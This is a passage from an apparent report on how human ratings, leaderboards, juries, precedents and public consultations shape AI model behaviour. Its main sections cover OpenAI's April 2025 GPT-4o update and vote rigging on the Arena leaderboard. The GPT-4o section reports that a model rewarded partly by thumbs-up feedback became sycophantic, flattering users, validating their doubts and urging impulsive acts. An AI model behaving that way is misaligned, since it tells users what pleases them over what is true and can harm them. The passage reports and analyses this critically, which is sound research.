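Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a different approach on HH-RLHF, where raters had judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Their reward model estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score, and the range is wide when raters' choices conflict. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model trained on all the data preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. The best version of the new model preferred it 13% of the time when scoring each answer by the low end of its range. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. These results are for reward models, and a chatbot trained on them might behave differently.

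Zhang and colleagues trained models to favor particular values, using an AI judge in place of raters, and showed that changing only the training answers can make a large difference. The fine-tuned models did little better than the originals when the answers were generated in the usual way, but beat them in about 70% to 90% of comparisons when the answers were deliberately varied. The same judge picked the training answers and scored the results, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from such data, but not whether people would like the model's answers.

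### Comparisons that nobody disputes

A defender of pooling can reply that most comparisons aren't contested, because one answer fails to follow the instructions or contains a bug. If raters differ on such a pair, somebody has probably made a mistake, and pooling lets independent mistakes cancel out. Halpern and colleagues accept that the standard method has worked well on tasks where raters largely agree. Replacing it everywhere would add cost and complexity for little benefit.

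The reply is a good reason to keep pooling as the default, but a less convincing reason to ignore contested questions, because people also disagree about topics that don't seem controversial. The people in the YouGov survey wanted different things even from travel tips. And when a dataset has only one rater per prompt, the developer can't distinguish a careless choice from a minority view, and so can't tell how many comparisons are contested.

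Finding out where raters disagree would be fairly cheap. If a developer normally collects one rating per prompt, having ten people rate a random 1% of prompts adds 9% to the number of ratings. If raters still disagree after checking the facts and the instructions, the developer can deliberately choose a rule for that kind of question. A reward model that estimates a range of scores could then help find similar prompts among the other 99%.

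## User ratings and public leaderboards

A chatbot's users decide whether to rate an answer, usually one from their own conversation, whereas developers choose their paid raters and the answers those raters compare. User ratings cost almost nothing to collect and reflect real use, but they depend on which users choose to respond and on what people enjoy hearing.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong, and they changed the model's standing instructions that night. On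 Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

During training, OpenAI scores answers with several weighted reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, new ways of using memory and user feedback, and an additional reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs data probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

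A modest shift in weight towards user ratings can make a flattering answer score higher than a candid one, just as a modest change to the weights in a rubric can. OpenAI's accounts don't give the weights it used.

OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment". It did not report retraining the model without the thumbs data to see how much difference they made, so they are a likely contributor rather than a proven cause. The evidence on memory is weaker. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a general effect. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April), OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It also described thumbs data as a regular part of training, so the update apparently differed in how it used them.

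Before the release, OpenAI had tried the new version on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between side-by-side responses, and how they used ChatGPT. These users seemed to like it, and OpenAI's other tests generally looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, and none of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured it. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

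The trial was a poor check because it counted much the same reactions that training had rewarded. A model trained to get thumbs-up will probably get more of them, whether its answers have become more useful or only more flattering.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behavior block a launch even when user trials look good. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process, and planned to take hands-on testing more seriously and offer some early versions to interested users. It also said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The tests and the power to block a launch address the failure most directly. Optional early versions bring in more volunteers, who may be even less typical than users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Measuring long-term satisfaction can also miss sycophancy, because flattery can keep people satisfied for a long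 time.

### Ratings from people who choose to give them

Suppose 10,000 people read an answer and 70% are satisfied. If 1% of the satisfied readers click thumbs-up and 4% of the dissatisfied readers click thumbs-down, the developer gets 70 positive and 120 negative ratings. An answer that most people liked has an approval rate of 37%. Collecting more ratings wouldn't help, because a million readers would produce the same percentage. To measure satisfaction accurately, the developer would have to ask a random sample of users and get most of them to reply.

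Ratings from people's own conversations can also reward sycophancy on contested questions. A chatbot can defend eating meat to someone who enjoys it, condemn it to someone who objects, and get a thumbs-up from both. Even a bridging rule would count this as agreement, although the two camps approved of different answers. The developer has to show both camps the same answer to find out whether both accept it.

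### How Arena ranks models

Public leaderboards let volunteers compare models from different companies. The best known is Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at UC Berkeley, and was later called LMArena. A user types any prompt, gets answers from two randomly selected models and votes for the better one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Arena counts only votes cast while the models are anonymous, and users can vote as often as they like.

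Arena then fits the Bradley-Terry formula to the votes, but it scores whole models instead of single answers and uses the Elo scale from chess. Ignoring ties, a model with a 100-point lead on this scale should win 64% of the time, and one with a 10-point lead only 51.4%.

A few votes can decide which model ranks first. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, searched a public set of 57,477 Arena votes for the most influential ones and found that reversing three of them changed the top model. They chose those votes with hindsight, and random changes hardly affected the overall ranking. When they counted only ranking changes larger than the margin of error, they needed 13 times as many votes on average across several datasets. First place was practically a tie, but a numbered list doesn't show how close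 the models are.

### Rigging the votes

A high rank brings publicity, customers and funding, so a developer might be tempted to cheat. Hiding the models' names is supposed to prevent this, but Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, showed that software could recognize a chosen model by its answers with more than 95% accuracy. In an attack they simulated using past votes, moving the second-ranked model to first place took 696 dishonest votes, and moving the fifth-ranked model there took 3,127. Since any one model rarely comes up, the attackers would have had to request about 45,000 pairs of answers in the first case and 206,000 in the second.

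Attackers can also raise their model's rank by voting in comparisons that don't include it. Arena calculates all scores together, so a model can rise when a close rival loses to another model. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, using simulations based on about 1.7 million past votes. With 20,000 dishonest votes, attackers raised their model about four places on average by waiting for it to appear, and about ten by using every comparison. In some cases, a few hundred votes were enough to move a model up.

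A developer can even cheat with honest votes. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, used about 100,000 public votes on 55 models and tried several methods:

- Adding up to 10,000 dishonest votes raised models by up to 20 places.
- Entering ten copies of a well-chosen rival raised models by up to 15 places, for the same reason that near-identical answers can change the winner of a Borda count.
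- Asking questions in a language that suited the model, and then voting honestly, also raised models by up to 15 places.
- Combining copies with selected questions raised models by up to 45 places, though only nine of them gained more than ten.

None of these researchers interfered with the live rankings. Arena's main text leaderboard is also much larger than the dataset Fleisig and colleagues used, and they found that the number of votes needed to move a model up grows roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard. Moving up two or three places took just under 2% of the votes in their data, which would be nearly 100,000 votes on a leaderboard with five million. Arena's rankings for code and search have far fewer votes and are easier to manipulate.

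One person going through 200 pairs of answers a day by hand would need almost three years to get through 206,000, so the greater danger is automated accounts that pose as users. Arena already had software to block bots, limits on how fast people can vote and a system for detecting malicious users. In January 2025, while working with Huang and colleagues, it was also adding logins and a test to tell people from programs. Arena knew of no attempts to manipulate its rankings at that time.

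These defenses make automation expensive, but they don't stop real people who coordinate their votes, like the Telegram subscribers who attacked a Community Note. Checks on voting patterns can catch some of them, but in tests by Min and colleagues, attackers who mixed in enough ordinary votes mostly escaped such a check.

Min and colleagues also tried a filter that discards unlikely results. At its strictest, it ignored any vote for a model with less than a 30% chance of winning. This reduced the attackers' gain to six or seven places, from nine or ten with the loosest filter. But if one model normally beats another 75% of the time, the strictest filter also discards the honest votes for the weaker model, much as eBay's tests could remove jurors with unusual standards.

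### Testing many versions in private

Developers can also gain an advantage by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined this using records of two million comparisons involving 243 models, from January 2024 to April 2025. It found that Meta tested 27 versions under code names in March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, and that Google tested ten between January and March. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, as they acknowledge.

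To see how much luck matters, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the scores gave no evidence of a real difference. That is correct, but margins that wide, about 20 points either way, also allow private testing to distort a ranking. If they are the usual 95% margins, the best of 27 identical copies would score roughly 20 points above its true level by luck alone. The advantage fades as new votes come in.

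Arena and its critics disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but they report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objected that such results depend on how much the researchers assume the versions differ. Arena calculated that a developer gains about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A model with an 11-point lead wins 51.6% of comparisons, a tiny advantage that could still change the order near the top.

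Singh and colleagues also argue that the rules were unfair because only some developers knew they could test many versions. Arena answered that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could do this if there was capacity, and that Cohere had tested nine unreleased models in 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI.

More testing also means more data on what Arena's users ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. To measure how much this data helps, they trained a small model with different shares of Arena data in the training mixture. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate against a fixed comparison model from 23.5% to 49.9% on 500 Arena prompts. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. As Arena pointed out,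 an AI judge chose the winners, so the gain may not carry over to human votes. The experiment still suggests that a model can get better at answering one audience's questions without improving in general.

### What Arena has changed

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records several new safeguards. In July 2025 Arena strengthened its filter for conversations in which users try to find out a model's name, and its limits on how often the same prompt counts. The stronger limits removed about 10% of all votes. In September it began removing votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns. It also began marking scores based on votes from anonymous testing as preliminary until enough people have voted after the model's release.

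The preliminary label deals with lucky scores, but Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test several unreleased versions, get the results privately and withdraw a version before testing ends. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and strictly limit the number of versions tested at a time, for example to three. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models, which they had also requested.

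Arena's ranking of AI agents, introduced in June 2026, also measures what people do, such as whether they download the resulting file or have to correct the model. These signals need careful design too. Arena at first scored how well a model responded to corrections, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, and one that got everything right earned none. Arena changed the rule in September.

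### Three problems that need different safeguards

Ratings from volunteers can mislead because the wrong mix of people takes part, honest raters reward pleasing answers, or someone cheats. A safeguard against one of these problems may not prevent the others.

| Problem | Example | Safeguards that help | Safeguards that don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative participants | Arena's users lean towards software developers | Random samples of users, weighting, separate results for each group | Blocking bots, collecting more votes from the same people |
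| Honest votes for pleasing answers | Trial users liked the sycophantic GPT-4o | Fact checks, tests for flattery, expert testers who can stop a launch | Logins, a perfectly representative sample |
| Deliberate manipulation | Automated accounts vote for one model | Logins, limits on voting, random assignment, investigation of linked accounts | Weighting by age or occupation, asking people to be honest |

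Arena's prompts reflect the particular interests of its users. Singh and colleagues mention a sample of 33,000 conversations with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. Weighting votes by user group can correct some of this skew. Suppose programmers cast 60% of the votes but make up 20% of a chatbot's users, and 70% of programmers prefer model A, compared with 40% of everyone else. Model A gets 58% of the raw votes but only 46% after the votes are weighted to match the chatbot's users. Arena does weight its comparisons, but it does so to balance how often models appear, not to adjust for who votes. Since November 2025 it has also published separate rankings for fields such as medicine and law, so readers can choose the questions closest to their own. Neither weighting nor separate rankings can recover the views of people who never vote.

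Meta's Llama 4 shows how a developer can do well on a leaderboard by exploiting honest votes. Arena's operators complained that Meta had not made it clear enough that its entry was a version customized "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They added the publicly available version to the site and tightened their rules.

Honest voters also have simpler biases. In May 2026 Arena began including votes from a new kind of comparison, which interrupts an ordinary chat with a single model. In these votes, people favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had just been using. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them from the scores, which it can do because nobody thinks an answer is better for being on the left. A preference for reassurance is harder to remove, because some people sincerely value being comforted more than being told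 the truth.

Developers can test for flattery without settling that dispute. They can ask a chatbot the same question twice, once as a user who defends eating meat and once as one who objects to it. The tone may reasonably differ, but if the chatbot tells both users they are right, its approval ratings are weak evidence of the quality of its arguments.

Honest votes on selected questions are the hardest case to classify, because a flood of similar questions can come from a developer favoring its own model or from enthusiasts who share an unusual hobby. Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight, which works whatever the motive. To counter copied models, they tried giving more weight to wins by highly ranked models. This cut the largest gain from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose from 2.74 places to 2.81.

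## Juries, precedents and public consultation for AI

Leaderboards and thumbs-up buttons add up people's reactions without identifying who disagrees or why. To examine disagreement before counting reactions, a developer can choose whose judgments matter, let raters argue with each other, tie new decisions to old ones, or consult the public about the rules themselves. Each of these methods gives someone a new kind of influence, such as the power to decide who sits on the jury.

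### Juries chosen by the developer

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets a developer choose the composition of a simulated jury. The paper tests the method on social media comments that a platform might remove as toxic. Its data contain 107,620 comments, each rated from 0 (not toxic) to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. Two people who rated the same comment disagreed 35.9% of the time about whether it was toxic at all.

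A model learns from these ratings to predict how each person in the pool would rate a new comment. The developer then specifies the makeup of a twelve-person jury, for example six women and six men. The computer draws 100 juries that fit the description, predicts every juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury and takes the median of the 100 averages. If the median is 1 or more, the comment is classified as toxic.

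Suppose one group rates a comment 1.3 on average and another rates it 0.8. If each group has six seats, the jury's average is 1.05 and the comment is judged toxic. If the first group has four seats and the second has eight, the average falls to 0.97 and the comment is judged acceptable. The program can search for the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a verdict, which shows how much the verdict depends on the developer's choice of jury.

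The predictions were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary model that makes one prediction for everybody. The improvement was largest for Black raters, whose error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. But a version given only the raters' demographics still had an error of 0.81, so most of the gain came from information about individuals. Race and gender were a weak proxy for opinion, as in the research by Wang and colleagues.

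Gordon and colleagues asked 18 volunteer moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries, 16 of which could be analyzed. The moderators gave non-white jurors 2.9 times the share they had in the original data. On average, their juries reversed 13.6% of the ordinary model's verdicts. Pairs of raters disagreed 46.4% of the time on comments whose verdicts were reversed, compared with 37.2% on the rest.

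The 13.6% probably overstates the effect of choosing different jurors, because the juries also ran on a better model. Running the same model with the original mix of raters would have separated the two effects. The figure also doesn't measure whether the new verdicts were better, since the moderators' ideas about who should decide are contestable.

A developer can also vary the jury with the subject, such as by reserving seats for women when a comment concerns women's rights. This selects jurors for their stake in the outcome, unlike Taobao's simulated routing of close cases, which selected them for their experience. Gordon and colleagues warn that a developer could exclude a relevant group or use the jury to evade blame. They recommend publishing the jury's composition and letting people challenge it, as parties to an American trial can challenge the removal of a juror.

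No real person takes part in the verdict, though, and a simulated juror can't point out that the comment is a quotation or revise its judgment after hearing an argument. Gordon later took part in work at OpenAI that went back to asking people for their reasons.

### Raters who discuss their disagreements

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues tested what discussion adds in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (2018). Crowd workers first classified short texts on their own. Those who disagreed then explained their answers, discussed the text and could revise their judgment. One task was fairly objective, and the other asked whether a text was sarcastic.

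Discussion made answers more accurate, but it did not settle every case. Whether a group reached agreement depended on how divided its members were at the start, why they disagreed, and how much and how well they discussed the case. A colleague can point out a word that a rater overlooked, but if two raters mean different things by sarcasm, there may be nothing in the text that resolves their disagreement.

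Experts also have trouble agreeing. In a 2019 study of sleep recordings, Schaekermann and other colleagues had 36 specialists work through 4,543 disputed cases. The specialists' backgrounds, the quality of the data and the clarity of the guidelines all affected whether they disagreed at first and whether they later resolved the disagreement. Their revisions changed measurements that doctors use to choose a treatment.

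More agreement does not prove that discussion corrected anything. Suppose three raters are each right 70% of the time and judge independently. They are unanimous in 37% of cases, and their majority is right in 78.4%. If they then discuss each split case and the dissenter always gives in, they become unanimous in every case. The average rater's accuracy rises from 70% to 78.4%, but a simple majority vote without discussion would have been just as accurate. In 30% of the split cases, the dissenter was right before giving in.

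A fair test of discussion among raters compares it with a majority vote rather than with individual raters. It should also record how often a lone rater who was right persuaded the other two. That count requires an answer key, so it is impossible on contested questions. On those questions, a developer could ask raters for a private judgment before the discussion and another a week later. Raters who were persuaded should still hold the new view, while those who merely gave in may return to the old one.

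Discussion is useful even when nobody changes their mind, because it can reveal why people disagree. If three raters find an answer about eating meat unfair because it omits farmers' livelihoods, the developer can add that point. If they instead think the chatbot should condemn eating meat, adding facts won't satisfy them. Either way, the developer should keep the ratings from before the discussion, so that minority views stay in the data even if a confident speaker sways the group.

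### Group statements drafted by AI

The Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, is an AI system designed to find a statement that a divided group can endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Participants in Britain wrote down their opinions on political questions. A language model drafted several possible group statements, and a reward model predicted how each participant would rank them. A voting rule then combined the predicted rankings to choose a statement. Participants criticized the chosen statement, and the system used their criticisms to revise it.

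The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Many moved closer to each other's views afterwards. The successful statements included dissenting opinions while respecting the majority position. The main results held in a virtual citizens' assembly with a demographically representative sample.

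A 56% preference is a modest lead over human mediators who were participants without professional training, and clear writing could account for some of that lead. A more basic criticism is that participants responded to a draft rather than to each other, so they could not question an opponent or hear why an issue mattered to that person. The system also did not check facts, so a group that shared a misconception could have agreed on a well-written statement of it.

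Like jury learning, the voting rule also used predicted rankings, but participants could then respond to the result. For contested AI behavior, the method could produce a draft rule and a list of objections to it. Whoever supplies the question and the model still has considerable influence over the draft, and people who endorse a compromise as a group may not want a chatbot to follow it.

### Past decisions as a guide

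Two honest people can read a written rule such as "be respectful" differently. In case law grounding, the decider looks at earlier decisions instead. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) divides the process into three steps. Software finds the past cases whose text is most similar to the new one. A person or a language model marks which are relevant. The most common decision among the relevant cases becomes the verdict, and a tie is settled by following the closest case.

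Chen and Zhang compared decisions based on precedents with decisions based on written guidelines. In one task, deciders judged whether moderators should keep or remove comments in three Reddit communities. In the other, they rated the toxicity of posts from 1 to 5. The study involved 95 people and an OpenAI model from the GPT-4 generation. An answer counted as correct if it matched the moderators' actual decision in the first task, or the average rating from people with similar experience of toxic posts in the second. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate decisions were with precedents than with written guidelines.

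| Whose past judgments | Gain for human deciders | Gain for the AI model |
|---|---|---|
| People who had seen toxic posts but had not been targeted | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| People who had been targeted by toxic posts | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| Moderators of r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Moderators of r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| Moderators of r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |

These are large gains, but some are based on very little data. The human result for r/Coronavirus comes from one batch of ten comments, and the one for r/Games comes from two batches. The model is also old, and a newer one might apply written rules better.

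In the four groups with significant gains, precedents helped only when they were binding. After marking the relevant cases, participants also gave their own verdict, which could depart from the precedents. In these groups, the free verdicts were not significantly more accurate than verdicts based on rules. The pattern was reversed in r/AmItheAsshole, where free verdicts were 20 points more accurate than verdicts based on rules, while binding precedents made no significant difference. Chen and Zhang suspect that this community's tolerance of ambiguous comments played a part.

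Accuracy here means predicting what a group would have decided. If the moderators had been unfair to newcomers, a perfect score would have required the same unfairness. Case law grounding is therefore a good way to apply a settled policy consistently, such as a policy on which medical questions a chatbot should refer to a doctor. But on a contested question, such as whether the chatbot should condemn eating meat, binding precedents would turn the first panel's values into a rule for everyone who asks later.

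### Who chooses the precedents

In their experiments, Chen and Zhang drew 10% of the past cases at random to use as precedents, without selecting for quality, and treated the decisions in them as reliable. Random selection keeps a developer from picking convenient cases, but it also lets in wrong decisions.

The method has no procedure for overturning a bad precedent. Suppose a decider marks five past comments as relevant, and moderators removed three of them and kept two, so the new comment must be removed too. If one of the removals was a mistake and someone deletes it from the record, the count becomes two to two, and the outcome follows the most similar case. If the developer adds each new verdict to the record, one mistake can also lead to others. Laprevotte's plan for publishing Community Notes by precedent carries the same risk.

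Such a system does have one advantage over vague rules, in that it can record which precedents supported each verdict. When a reviewer overturns a precedent, the developer can find and reopen every decision that relied on it. The reviewer should be independent of the people who made the original decision, for the same reason that Croatian Wikipedia's editors needed an appeal outside their own edition.

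OpenAI's staff choose the examples in its Model Spec, a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that these are short prompts near a difficult boundary, usually with one acceptable and one unacceptable answer. In one, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should help without first demanding an ethical justification. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final text. Outsiders can object publicly but can't overturn an example.

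### Two public consultations

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited the public to help write an AI constitution in 2023. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes how they collected views on Polis, a website where participants write short statements and vote on each other's, and then trained a language model on the result. OpenAI reported pilot studies with around 1,000 people in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, then held its own consultation in 2025.

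| | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | About 1,000 adults in the United States, selected to be representative | About 1,000 people in 19 countries, all able to read English |
| Task | Write statements and vote on them | Rank four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explain why |
| Amount of input | 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes | Rankings, reasons and criteria for about 1,000 prompts |
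| Aggregation rule | Support across opinion groups | No vote on rules; staff and AI models inferred proposals |
| Left out | Statements that divided the groups, and those that staff removed | Most disagreement within the crowd |
| Result | An experimental model, and later one principle for Claude | Changes to the wording of the Model Spec |
| Last word | Anthropic | OpenAI |

Polis sorts participants into groups that vote alike. In Anthropic's consultation it found two. It then calculates a bridging score for each statement by multiplying, across all groups,

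(number who agree + 1) / (number who voted + 2)

Suppose one group has 700 members and the other 300. A statement with 90% support in the larger group and 40% in the smaller has 75% support overall but a score of about 0.36. A statement with 70% support in both groups has less support overall but a higher score, 0.49. As on Community Notes, a statement can't score high just because the larger group supports it.

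The rule also excludes the most contested questions. One statement put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. The groups disagreed about both, so neither entered the constitution. The trained model will still face conflicts between liberty and welfare, and its answers will depend on its other principles and earlier training.

Anthropic's staff removed unsuitable statements, merged similar ones and reworded the rest as instructions. About half of the resulting constitution overlapped with the one Anthropic had written itself. A model trained on the public version showed less bias on nine social dimensions than a model trained on Anthropic's, and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. People found the two models about equally helpful and harmless. The public model remained an experiment, but in 2024 Anthropic added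 a disability rights principle from the project to the constitution of its Claude 3 models.

OpenAI asked participants to rank answers to prompts it had selected, then compared their rankings with those of an AI model that applied the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for model behavior. It did not ask participants to read the rules. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), people agreed with the model about 80% of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced the model's rankings, so the 80% doesn't measure support for the rules alone. Having the same model rank the answers without the Model Spec would have shown how much the rules contributed.

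Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used two methods to turn them into proposed changes. In the first, an AI model suggested changes and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to the crowd's. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and an AI model checked the drafts against participants' written reasons. Unlike the automated method, the researcher noticed that people wanted the chatbot to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent.

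Under the 27 October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the model should be supportive when a user shows indirect signs of suicide risk, such as when someone who has lost their job and can't pay rent asks where to buy rope. The public consultation may have contributed to this rule, but OpenAI's reviewers also considered safety policy and changes already under way, so the rule can't be attributed to the consultation alone.

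OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the consultation, describes how OpenAI clarified its wording on political content. The old wording allowed general persuasive content that did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group. The new wording made clear that this includes content for a broad audience about any politician, party or campaign. OpenAI did not adopt two more permissive proposals that many participants favored. One would have allowed more political content tailored to particular audiences. The other would have allowed erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI already intended to allow this, but postponed it because safeguards needed more research and product work.

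One reason for caution was that participants had judged answers one at a time, without weighing erotica against children's safety or tailored messages against mass manipulation. Another was that OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* prohibit campaign messages for individuals or segments of the electorate, even if a person reviews them before they go out. But OpenAI never showed participants the final proposals. It could have explained these risks and asked participants whether they still wanted the changes.

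### Criteria written by the crowd

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), the January 2026 successor to OpenAI's consultation, makes people's reasons easier to inspect. It contains criteria that the same participants rated or wrote for 986 prompts. Participants scored each criterion from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this). The full version keeps about 15,000 criteria, including contradictory ones. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated criteria per prompt that are supposed to be compatible.

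In the full version, each criterion has the weight

average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

The fourth root gives criteria with more raters only slightly more weight. A criterion that 16 people rate 5 on average has a weight of 5 × 2 = 10, the same as one that a single participant writes and rates 10. Participants rated their own additions and never saw anyone else's, so a few people with extreme ratings could have a large influence. Other researchers could use the published data to try a different formula.

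The shorter version counts all its criteria equally but selects them largely by average rating, so a criterion that one participant wrote and rated 10 could still make the list. It also favors dominant views, as Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted the answer to avoid moral commentary, while others wanted it to assess the effects on women. The shorter version includes gender equality. For a parent who wants to talk to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay, one criterion is a neutral tone without personal opinions. Another is that the model affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many people would support both, but someone with traditional religious beliefs would be unlikely to consider the second neutral.

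To test the criteria, the researchers had 982 people, 297 of them new, rank fresh answers to 140 prompts. The higher-scoring answer won just over 60% of individual comparisons. When the researchers first averaged everyone's rankings, the scores matched about 75% of the comparisons. The 75% figure is useful for predicting a crowd's overall order, but averaging hides the people who ranked the answers differently.

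The scores are meant as a diagnostic, and Hitzig and colleagues stress that a higher score isn't always better. Criteria are still better than rankings alone. If a model loses points for failing to recommend a lawyer, people can argue about whether it should have recommended one, and a developer can remove that criterion and see whether the result changes.

### Consultation without power

OpenAI begins its account of the 2025 consultation by writing that "no single person or institution should define" ideal AI behavior for everyone. Yet OpenAI selected the prompts, interpreted the answers and decided which proposals to adopt. Critics object that such consultations lend a company legitimacy without giving the public any power. The company can cite the results when people agree with the company and appeal to safety or feasibility when they don't.

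The later history of the erotica proposal supports this objection. In October 2025, two months after putting the proposal off, OpenAI announced that it would allow erotica for adults. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive defended the decision against public criticism. The Model Spec published later that month still barred erotica by default. *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that OpenAI shelved the plan indefinitely in March 2026 after objections from staff, advisers and investors. The participants who had favored the feature could not make OpenAI introduce it, while people inside or close to the company could stop it.

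A defender can reply that a binding vote would have been worse. A thousand English readers who agreed to take a survey have no mandate from anyone else, and they saw only part of the problem. OpenAI remains responsible for harm its models cause, so it needs to be able to refuse a dangerous proposal. It also published the data and the kinds of proposal it had not adopted, so outsiders can criticize its choices. Even without a binding vote, participants can point out something the staff have overlooked, such as indirect signs of suicidal intent.

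This is a good defense of consultation as research, but a weak one if the developer claims that the public helped decide. In Coyne's terms, participants supplied evidence about what people want, which doesn't bind the developer. Helping to decide would require authority over at least some questions, and neither company gave participants that authority.

Bachmann and colleagues argue that collective input should begin with whether to build a system for a given purpose. Both consultations began after the company had decided to build a general chatbot, and asked only how it should behave. Bachmann and colleagues also argue that people should decide democratically how much weight each group gets, and suggest that a deliberative council advised by experts could do this.

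A fairer procedure may not win over people who disagree with the outcome. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed American Facebook users decisions about removing content and randomly varied who had supposedly made them. Users considered expert panels more legitimate than juries of users, but whether they agreed with the decision mattered more than who had made it. The experiment covered single decisions on one platform, so it doesn't show how people would feel about a procedure they had helped to design.

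A developer could give participants some power without letting them override safety rules. Before the consultation, it could list the questions on which it will follow the result, such as whether a chatbot should volunteer an opinion on eating meat. On other questions, it could promise to respond in writing to every proposal that wins support across opposing groups, and to show participants the final wording before adopting it. An outside body could check whether the developer kept these promises.

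## The procedures compared on one contested question

A developer that promises to follow the public's view on some questions still has to decide how to count people's opinions. An invented case shows how much that decision matters. A user asks a chatbot whether the death penalty is ever justified. Answer X says no, answer Y says yes, and answer Z gives both sides' arguments. Of 100 raters, 60 rank the answers X, Z, Y from best to worst, and 40 rank them Y, Z, X. All the raters find Z acceptable and reject the opposing side's answer.

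| Procedure | Result | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each pair | X | X beats Y and Z by 60 to 40 |
| Pooled comparisons (Borda count) | X | X 120 points, Z 100, Y 80 |
| Random jury of 13, choosing between X and Z | Usually X | X wins 77% of the time |
| Number of comments, if side B comments five times as often | Y | Y 200, X 60 |
| Majority vote after someone has removed 21 members of side A | Y | Y 40, X 39 |
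| Simple majority of tokens, if one member of side B holds 25% | Y | Side B 54.5%, side A 45.5% |
| 65% of tokens, as at UMA | None | Neither side has enough |
| Approval from both groups | Z | Z has 100% in each group, X and Y have 0% in one |

Nobody changes their mind from one row to the next, yet each answer wins at least once.

### Why the results differ

Here the Borda count can't help the balanced answer, Z, although *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), which treats AI training methods as voting rules, describes it as favoring consensus candidates. Z gets one point from every rater, so it has 100 points however the raters split. X gets two points from each member of side A, so it wins whenever side A is the majority.

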